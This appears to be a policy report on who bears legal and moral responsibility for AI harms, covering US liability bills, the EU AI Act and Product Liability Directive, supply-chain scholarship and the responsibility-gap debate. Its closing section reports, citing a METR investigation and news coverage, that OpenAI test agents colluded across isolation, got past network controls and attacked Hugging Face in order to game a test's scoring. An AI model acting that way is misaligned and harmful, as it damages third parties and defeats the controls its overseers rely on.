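PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as introduced on September 29, 2025 and places it with the Senate Judiciary Committee. In late August 2026 another tracker, PolicyRisk, still listed it only as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends on January 3, 2027. Someone would then have to reintroduce it, and Durbin is retiring. In February 2026, an Illinois state senator proposed a similar law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence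 Design Requirements Act* (2026).

### The Senate's proposals of autumn 2026

Senators took up liability again in September 2026 after a series of break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Hawley held a hearing on September 30. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse.

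The main proposal is the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is worse than carelessness. But *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test for developers that is closer to negligence. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

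If that is the test, there will rarely be a dispute about what the developer knew. An agent good enough to repair software can usually also find ways to break into it, and every large developer knows this. Cases would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. The same report has a more lenient test for operators, who are liable only if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage.

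Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that ordinary state injury law is flexible enough to cover some of these cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a requirement that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Ohm also recommended strict liability, but in a much narrower form than Weil proposes. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he would impose it on developers and deployers for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident.

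The attack on Hugging Face is an odd test of who should answer for new uses, because nobody had repurposed anything and OpenAI was both the developer and the operator. A law that makes OpenAI pay for its own escaped agents would have little bearing on cases where a customer deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime.

The proposals are unlikely to pass. Most Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes separate talks about a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. President Trump hinted that he would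 not sign such a bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

Accounts differ on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had already introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they had announced plans to do so. On October 7, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. These proposals will also have to start over if they have not passed by January 3.

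### Whether software is a product

A defective-product claim applies only if the item that caused the harm counts as a product. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product mainly as a tangible thing sold commercially, though it lets courts include other things when their distribution and use are similar enough. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, partly because authors might otherwise be afraid to publish. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as one.

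A chatbot resembles both the book and the software. Its replies are words, but a company designed the system that produces them, tested it and chose when it should refuse. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The distinction is sensible, but it will be hard to apply when the alleged defect is that the chatbot will say certain things.

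Congress could settle the matter by statute, as the European Union has. The AI LEAD Act would do so very broadly, covering any software that uses statistical or other computational methods to help make predictions or recommendations, which could include a weather app. Congress cannot remove the free-speech question by declaring, as the bill does, that it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech".

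### Judging foresight after the event

Harms look more predictable once they have happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a story about a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against floods. Of the people who considered the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Telling people to guard against hindsight did not noticeably reduce this effect.

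Developers have reason to worry about hindsight, since a jury in a death case sees one terrible conversation and not the millions of harmless ones. The best protection is evidence from before the harm, such as safety tests, internal warnings and published advice. If OpenAI's own documentation describes a danger, a jury can tell without hindsight that the company knew about it. Similarly, for claims about warnings, the AI LEAD Act would require the claimant to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it from the scientific knowledge of the time. But relying on documents may also discourage companies from writing risks down, unless courts treat a failure to investigate as carelessness too.

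Under Weil's version of strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the developer took enough care. Hindsight can still affect the ruling, because the court may have to decide whether the harm was among the risks that made the activity dangerous.

### Benefits that other people receive

The worry that liability will keep useful models off the market applies to models that developers charge for as well as those they give away. A developer that charges for its model may still receive only a small part of the value the model creates, while paying for all the harm it causes. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2% of the value of their innovations.

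Strict liability is the rule most exposed to this objection. Its defenders can answer that the people a model injures should not subsidise those who benefit from it. A government that wants more AI models for drug discovery, for example, could pay for them with grants or prizes. That is fairer, provided the government does pay. If it introduces only the liability, some useful models will never appear.

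### Small developers and open models

A $2 million safeguard is a minor expense for OpenAI but more than most university laboratories can afford. A negligence rule partly accounts for this difference. If a laboratory's model has a hundredth of the users and does a hundredth of the expected harm, the same safeguard would prevent only $40,000 in harm, and the laboratory would not be careless to omit it. But being small does not excuse a group that releases something as dangerous as a large company's product.

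Small companies also have less to lose. A company with $10 million in assets cannot pay for a $500 million harm, so a safeguard that cuts the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.2% saves it at most $80,000. If the safeguard costs $2 million, the company has no financial reason to buy it. Weil would therefore require developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance. An insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge about $5 million without the safeguard and $1 million with it, plus its own costs, so the safeguard would be worth buying. But insurers might refuse to cover a risk they cannot estimate, and the premiums would keep some small companies out of the market.

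Open models are the hardest case for this view. The AI LEAD Act's liability provisions do not exempt developers that are small or give their work away. They protect a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial modification, but a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. Developers often publish a model's weights so that other people can adapt them. Thousands of add-ons depicting real people were on Civitai by the end of 2024, so a developer that releases an image generator now would find it hard to claim that it did not expect more.

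## The view that responsibility divides along the supply chain

A company that releases an image generator can expect strangers to adapt it, but it does not choose whose face they train it on. Many legal scholars think responsibility in a case like this should be divided among the parties involved, and the European Union has written a similar view into law. On this view, each party answers for what it controls and for what it knows or could reasonably find out. Someone who alters a system or gives it a new purpose takes over the duties attached to that decision.

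With Whisper, OpenAI would be responsible for testing the model and disclosing that it invents sentences, Nabla for how well its medical version works, and a hospital for giving doctors time to check the notes. The hard parts are deciding how much each owes and finding out what each did.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to find one who is responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computers in 1996 and later helped update it for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper points out that one group may define the task and collect the data, another may choose the type of model, a third may train many versions and keep the one that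 scores best, and a fourth may monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose which version to keep.

Pre-trained models increase the number of people involved in making a system. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and smaller companies could use it as it was or fine-tune it. The maker designs such a model for many purposes, while each user has a particular one in mind. Cooper and colleagues think that this gap can cause harm, and that the maker may be partly to blame if it said too little about what the model was for. Many people also work on the pre-trained model itself, so the problem of dividing responsibility exists within each component too.

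Cooper and colleagues call tracing these harms "an addressable technical challenge" and do not conclude that nobody is responsible. They are probably right about the facts. Good records can show which dataset a company used and who changed the model afterwards, but not whose job it was to notice that the model did not suit its new use. The maker should state the model's limits and the user should check that the model suits the new use, and harm often follows when both do this badly.

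### Companies that each control a part

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that a company that builds software from other companies' components often no longer controls the whole product. An application may send data to another company's computers and receive an answer, so each company keeps control of its own part for as long as the application runs. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software, made for universities, that used Amazon's face recognition. If the face recognition works badly for some groups of students, so does the monitoring software, and the university may find out only when students complain.

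Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in its supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. It knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Because the developer does not know all the settings in which people use its model, and the customer does not know how the developer trained it, often nobody knows enough about both the training and the uses to assess the risks properly. This is a problem for a view that assigns duties partly by knowledge, unless the law also makes companies share what they know.

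On this view, companies bear unequal shares of responsibility because they differ in how much they influence the result. A company that only rents out storage may have little or no effect on it, while a large provider of models may determine most of it. The provider also has more power, because a small customer depends on it far more than it depends on any one customer. European data protection law offers a partial precedent. The EU's Court of Justice has held that several organisations can be responsible for one chain of data processing, each for the stages it influences, even if some of them never had access to the data.

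*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Different parties can rank highest on different factors. A hospital might contribute most to a particular error by skipping its checks, while Nabla knows most about how often such errors occur and OpenAI could prevent the most errors. There is no formula for combining the four factors, so a court or legislature would have to decide which matters most.

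### Tracing the intentions behind a system

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, tries to find a single principle. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers of human decisions. Someone chooses what the system will be trained to achieve. A developer selects the data and trains the system on it. A deployer decides on the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards. A user writes a request. The people who run or use the system have to watch for harm and correct it. At each layer, Hilbert would have a court determine whether the decision was really that party's, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of the responsibility should be.

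His main illustration is a die. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds without choosing how any roll will land. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, which the developer has weighted through training. The developer did not choose any particular sentence, but it chose the process that makes some kinds of sentence more likely than others. If it knew that the process sometimes produces dangerous sentences, it cannot use the unpredictability of the output as an excuse.

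Responsibility shifts along the supply chain when someone changes the safeguards. In one of Hilbert's examples, a user mentions a school shooting and then looks up a particular school and nearby gun shops. If the company running the chatbot had removed its memory between turns and left out safeguards, Hilbert would hold that company more responsible than the one that trained the model.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who blames the machine, but it is less helpful for dividing responsibility among the parties, because each of them intended something. Hilbert assigns more responsibility to a party whose intention was more specific. The maker of a general-purpose model has very unspecific intentions, so on this measure it could reduce its responsibility by declining to say what the model is for. Cooper and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, since they treat an unclear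 purpose as a reason to blame the maker. Hilbert can reply that the maker is still responsible for what it should have known. But then responsibility depends mostly on what each party could have foreseen, particularly for repurposed systems, where nobody earlier in the chain intended the new use.

### Who becomes the provider under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the fullest attempt to put such a division into law. It requires companies to make AI safe and lets regulators fine those that don't, but leaves most questions of compensation to other laws.

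The European Commission's *Article 3* page distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A vendor therefore cannot advertise a tool for screening job applicants and then disclaim that use in the manual. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

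In its *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), the law firm White & Case complains that the definition of misuse leaves it unclear whether the relevant intention is the provider's, the deployer's or someone else's. But the definition of intended purpose names the provider, so the answer is clear when a company first sells a system. It is less clear after a customer changes the purpose, because the customer may have become the provider.

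The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must manage the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so its provider does not have to assess these risks for every serious decision a customer might use it to make. The Act deals with those customers separately.

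Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider with documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

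When the Act was still a draft, Cobbe and colleagues criticised it for making a customer responsible for the training and testing of a system that the customer had not built and could not inspect. Companies that could never show they complied would have a reason to pretend they did. The developer's duty to help the customer partly answers this criticism, but the exemption brings much of the problem back. A developer can avoid the duty by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms, and the customer who ignores the prohibition is probably the one least able to manage alone. In an American court, such a prohibition could count as evidence that the developer expected the use.

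*How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, in CEE Legal Matters, gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft forbids this use. The employer might become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it, a risk that a lawyer quoted in the article calls a "massive time bomb".

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) divide responsibility differently for one harm. They ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making them. Under this ban, a user's decision to misuse an image generator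 does not relieve the provider, whereas a change of purpose can under Article 25. The ban does not cover someone who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, because the definition of "deployer" excludes personal activity, so criminal law has to deal with such cases.

### The one-third rule

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model might also become the provider of a new model. The AI Act does not specify how much change this takes, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the question. According to the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). The Commission assumes a significant change when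 the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10²⁴ operations. A substantial fine-tune of 10²¹ operations is a thousandth of that limit.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 30 billion weights on a 1,000-token CV therefore takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The fine-tune of 10²¹ operations could process about 5.6 million such CVs. To reach the limit, a company would need about 5.6 billion, more than half the number of people alive.

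The rule can also depend on what the original developer discloses. If a modifier does not know how much computation went into training the original model and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The model in the example is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its limit would fall thirtyfold, from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². A company that used 10²³ operations to modify it would be a provider if the laboratory had kept its figure secret and the company could not estimate it, but not if the figure was public.

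The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether its purpose has changed. A company can turn a general model into a CV screener with written instructions and no further training, and a hobbyist can make an image generator produce fake pictures of one woman using about 20 photographs. Another company might use more than a third as much computation as the original training took to improve a model's Finnish without changing its purpose.

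The Commission can fairly reply that the rule is meant to determine who has to document a model, not to detect a change of purpose, and that Article 25 covers the purposes of systems built on the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most people who adapt models should escape the duties of a model's provider, and that those who cross the limit need to document only their own changes. A numerical limit is also easy to apply. But it is a doubtful guide even to risk, since it takes very little computation to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could reject the limit.

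### What the 2026 amendments delayed

Most of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

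The duties of general-purpose model providers stayed on schedule. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. For now, the rules for the largest developers are in force, but the rules for people who put their models to serious new uses are not yet. High-risk systems already on sale when the latter rules begin to apply will mostly be exempt unless someone changes the systems significantly, which gives vendors a reason to sell early.

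### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into their national laws. It defines software as a product, including software used over the internet, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

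A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse. The directive and the AI Act can therefore place responsibility on different parties when a customer puts an unaltered system to a new use. The customer may take over the provider's duties under the AI Act, while the manufacturer may still have to compensate the injured person under the directive if the use was foreseeable. The manufacturer cannot reduce that compensation on the ground that a third party also contributed to the harm.

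Liability can move when somebody alters the product. A person who substantially modifies it outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This is a better test for repurposing than a threshold of a third of the training computation. The modifier is not liable for defects in parts the modification did not affect. But a developer that carefully predicts how people will adapt its model may keep more liability than one that never considered it.

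The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Whether the exemption protects a large company that gives a model away, as OpenAI did with Whisper, will depend on how courts interpret "commercial activity".

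The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims therefore depend on national law and on older EU rules about discrimination and personal data.

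### From a language model to a CV screener

To see how these laws fit together, suppose a laboratory trains the model described above, using 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and sells access to it. A vendor fine-tunes it on 100,000 CVs and sells the result as a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. An employer buys the program and interviews only applicants with high scores.

The vendor's fine-tune takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one 50,000th of the limit, so the vendor does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. It is still the provider of a high-risk system because it sells a hiring tool under its own name. The law firm CMS writes in *General-purpose AI models* that responsibility in such a supply chain does not always fall on one company.

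| Party | What it decides | Main duties under the AI Act | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Training data and methods; general safeguards | Document the model for regulators and the vendor; adopt a copyright policy; summarise the training data | Since 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Vendor | Fine-tuning; scoring; instructions | Manage risks, including foreseeable misuse; check data quality; keep records; allow for human oversight; register the system | From 2 December 2027 |
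| Employer | Whether to buy; the cut-off score; who reviews the results | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; keep logs; inform applicants | From 2 December 2027 |

From December 2027, the laboratory and the vendor will also need a written agreement about the information and technical access that the vendor requires.

Suppose the program marks people down for career breaks, and women's scores are on average lower than men's by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The vendor tests the program with a cut-off that half the men pass. About 42% of the women pass, or 84 for every 100 men if equal numbers apply. The employer has many applicants and sets a cut-off that only 5% of the men pass. Now about 3.3% of the women pass, or 65 for every 100 men. (This assumes that both groups' scores follow the usual bell curve and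 are equally spread out.)

The laboratory's model may have learned to penalise career breaks, the vendor failed to correct this, and the employer's cut-off made the effect much worse. Removing the penalty would solve the problem at any cut-off, so the vendor was in the best position to prevent it. But the employer could have counted how many women it was rejecting. If the vendor had warned against very high cut-offs in its instructions, the employer's share of the blame would be larger.

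A rejected woman's clearest claim is against the employer under equality law. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. She can't claim for a lost job under the Product Liability Directive, but the vendor may be liable under data protection law. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision about a person if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a CV score. She would find it much harder to win anything from the laboratory, which has no relationship with her and may never have known about the program.

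American law may hold the vendor responsible more directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates. A 2024 ruling let the claim go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Hilbert describes the company as having been held liable, but the ruling did not decide that.

Now suppose the employer uses the same program, unaltered, to choose which existing staff to dismiss. Article 25's rule about a change of purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, and this one was. The rule about substantial modification covers a change of purpose, but the definition refers to "a change to an AI system", and the employer has changed only how it uses the scores. On a literal reading, the employer would not become the provider. It would still break its duty to follow the instructions, but nobody would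 have to assess the program again for use in dismissals. COMPAS also moved from supervision to sentencing without any change to the software.

### When each party points to the next

A laboratory can say that the vendor chose to score people, the vendor can say that the employer set the cut-off, and the employer can say that it trusted the vendor. Because each statement is true, critics worry that dividing responsibility gives every defendant a reasonable excuse. If the developer were always liable, they argue, the victim would at least know whom to sue. In Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the problem of many hands has already led to calls for strict liability or "enterprise liability", which holds a whole business or industry responsible.

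The law partly solves this by dividing the duties without making the victim collect from each party separately. Suppose a wrong drug in a medical note causes €200,000 of harm, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to the model's developer, 50% to the company that made the note-taking tool and 30% to the hospital. If each party pays only its own share and the toolmaker has gone bankrupt, the patient gets €100,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full €200,000 from either the developer or the hospital, which then settle between themselves how much each pays. The Product Liability Directive applies this rule to companies that are liable for the same damage.

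That is good for the patient, but a developer that was 20% at fault may end up paying the share of a company it did not choose and could not supervise. The developer could reasonably object, particularly if it is small, but the alternative is to leave the loss with the patient, who was not at fault.

Joint liability also does not help someone who cannot prove that any particular company did anything wrong. Hilbert suggests that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and had no safer design available. The directive is more cautious and lets courts presume a defect if, for instance, a company refuses to disclose evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

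### What a small employer can find out

Dividing duties by control and knowledge assumes that each party can learn what it needs to know. A shop that hires three people a year cannot work out from its own applicants whether a program is unfair to women. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that when several companies in a chain add standing instructions to a language model, each usually sees only its own and is often unaware of what the others have added.

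*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that work documenting the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains is still relatively undeveloped. This makes it hard to estimate how often the party with a legal duty also has the information to fulfil it.

Supporters can answer that this is a reason to require disclosure. The AI Act requires model providers to tell the companies that build on their models about training data, intended tasks and acceptable uses, with exceptions for some open-source models. The vendor has to give the employer instructions. If everyone complies, a small employer needs only to read those instructions and act sensibly, which is fair to ask of a business that decides who gets a job.

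Disclosure works less well when the danger comes from combining the vendor's system with the customer's choice of cut-off. In the CV example, the vendor could have reported the 84-to-100 ratio honestly, and the employer could have found it acceptable. To reveal the danger, the vendor would have had to report results at several cut-offs, or the employer would have had to ask for them. A large employer might think to ask, but a small shop probably would not, so the vendor should have the duty to test the cut-offs its customers are likely to use.

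### Contracts that shift the duties back

Even when a legislature divides responsibility carefully, a large supplier can undo much of that division in its terms of service. Cobbe and colleagues describe providers that offer smaller customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines contractual approaches for cases where it is unclear whether the original provider or the modifier has to comply with the AI Act.

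Some contract terms that divide responsibility are harmless or even useful, because the parties may know better than a legislature which of them can run a test or buy insurance cheaply. The AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to draw up voluntary model terms. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot exclude or limit what a company owes an injured person, but the companies can mostly still decide among themselves who finally bears the cost. In data protection cases, the Court of Justice has given more weight to what each party did than to what their contract called them.

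The protection is weaker for duties meant to prevent harm. A laboratory that forbids all high-risk uses of its general chatbot does not have to help an employer that uses it to screen CVs, even if the laboratory could easily have predicted that employers would use it this way. The EU could limit this exemption to providers that make a reasonable effort to enforce their own prohibitions. A laboratory that runs its model on its own computers could look for customers who send it thousands of CVs, but one that publishes the weights would have no way to do so.

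## The view that for some harms no one can fairly be blamed

The views described so far disagree about whose choice caused a harm, but they assume that somebody's did. Some philosophers think that a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, even if a court can find out exactly what everyone did. People who hold this view usually still want a fund or an insurer to compensate the injured person.

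### Matthias's argument

The classic statement comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He argues from four premises:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among several actions.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks this control, because the machine goes on changing its own rules in use, in response to people and situations that the maker cannot predict.
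3. The user often lacks it too, because the machine works too fast to supervise or has information that the user does not.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

If all this is true, nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms, and such harms will become more common as the machines spread. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The system learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some mistakes. The manufacturer could not have predicted this one, and the building's owner only switched the system on.

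The premise about the maker needs updating, because a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of what people might type. Hilbert cites an estimate that the number of possible inputs to GPT-4 has about 640,000 digits.

A more serious weakness is that people often deserve blame for harms they could predict only in general terms. A drunk driver can be blamed for a crash because she chose to drive, even though she did not know whom she would hit and may have had no control over the car by then. Matthias considers a maker who knows that 97% of its elevators run close to their best, and argues that this statistic neither guarantees against errors nor settles who is responsible. But if the maker knew that the other 3% sometimes stranded people, and a cheap alarm would have helped, it could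 deserve blame for omitting it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without proper warnings. His argument therefore works best for harms that remain after the maker and the user have taken every reasonable precaution.

### What his critics reject

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices rather than something that depends on one fixed test of control. In his view, these practices include asking for reasons and correcting behaviour as well as blaming, and people can extend them to new technologies. Matthias could accept much of this. The owner can demand an explanation from the manufacturer and have the elevator retrained, even if nobody deserves blame for the missed meeting.

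Peter Königs (2022) doubts that there are harms for which neither the maker nor the user is responsible, but he does not rule them out. He argues that defenders of this "responsibility gap" have not said clearly when both lack responsibility. He also asks why a gap would matter if it did occur. A legislature can make a company pay for harm without first deciding that it deserves blame, so companies could still have a reason to be careful even if nobody could blame them.

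Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there may be nobody to blame for some harms, but in 2021 they rejected the assumption that there is a single responsibility gap, caused mainly by machine learning. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could arise when a Whisper transcript includes an invented drug. There may be nobody to blame for the error (a gap in culpability). The clinician may be unable to explain the note to the patient (moral accountability), and a public hospital may be unable to explain its use of the tool to citizens (public accountability). Perhaps nobody at the hospital thought it was their job to prevent such errors (active responsibility). A hospital can close this last gap by giving someone the job, even if the question of blame remains unsettled.

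John Danaher (2022) also accepts that gaps occur, but he rejects the assumption that they are always bad. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will wrong somebody whatever she does, and she bears the burden of that responsibility. Danaher argues that letting a machine make some tragic choices may be worthwhile, partly because it relieves people of this burden. His argument applies to few of the cases in this report, since nobody faced a tragic choice when a clinic bought a note-taking program. Even in the ventilator case, someone would have to choose the machine and approve the rule it follows.

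Hilbert denies that there is a responsibility gap because he traces every output to human intentions. He compares developers to parents, whose child is unpredictable but has been shaped by their decisions. But the comparison also shows that tracing intentions is not enough to establish blame, since parents intend to raise a child and influence nearly everything about her, yet are not to blame for everything she does. Hilbert also accepts that people can be less culpable for what they could not foresee.

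### What people can owe without being to blame

Suppose a driver has her car serviced on time, the brakes fail anyway, and she hits a parked van. She does not deserve blame. She should still stop and tell the van's owner what happened, and many people would say she should make sure he is paid. Most countries also require her to have bought insurance before driving.

These duties have different grounds. She owes an explanation because she was there and the owner was not. She may owe repair because she created the risk for her own benefit, or because she has more reason than the owner to bear the loss. The duty to insure applies before anyone knows whether there will be an accident. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. His argument can still seem to show that nobody owes anything, because he says at the start that he will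 mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most difficult recent case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. No person chose the harmful use, so under the adopter view, only OpenAI could be blamed.

The test measured how well the agents could exploit flaws in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, describes what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked,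 and they joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Within hours the agents had worked out answers that would have passed. They did not rely on these answers because they wrongly inferred that the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check. Nobody could have been expected to predict that a mistake about how a test was scored would lead to an attack on another company.

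METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse very long records. OpenAI could redact what they published, though METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

OpenAI gives a slightly different motive. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the company says the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after it was over and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama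 AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Matthias's conditions for blame do not seem to be met if the question is whether anyone at OpenAI knew about this attack and could have stopped it while it was going on. California's lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI knew and did beforehand. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, saying that the incident "was entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed protections from them during testing, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

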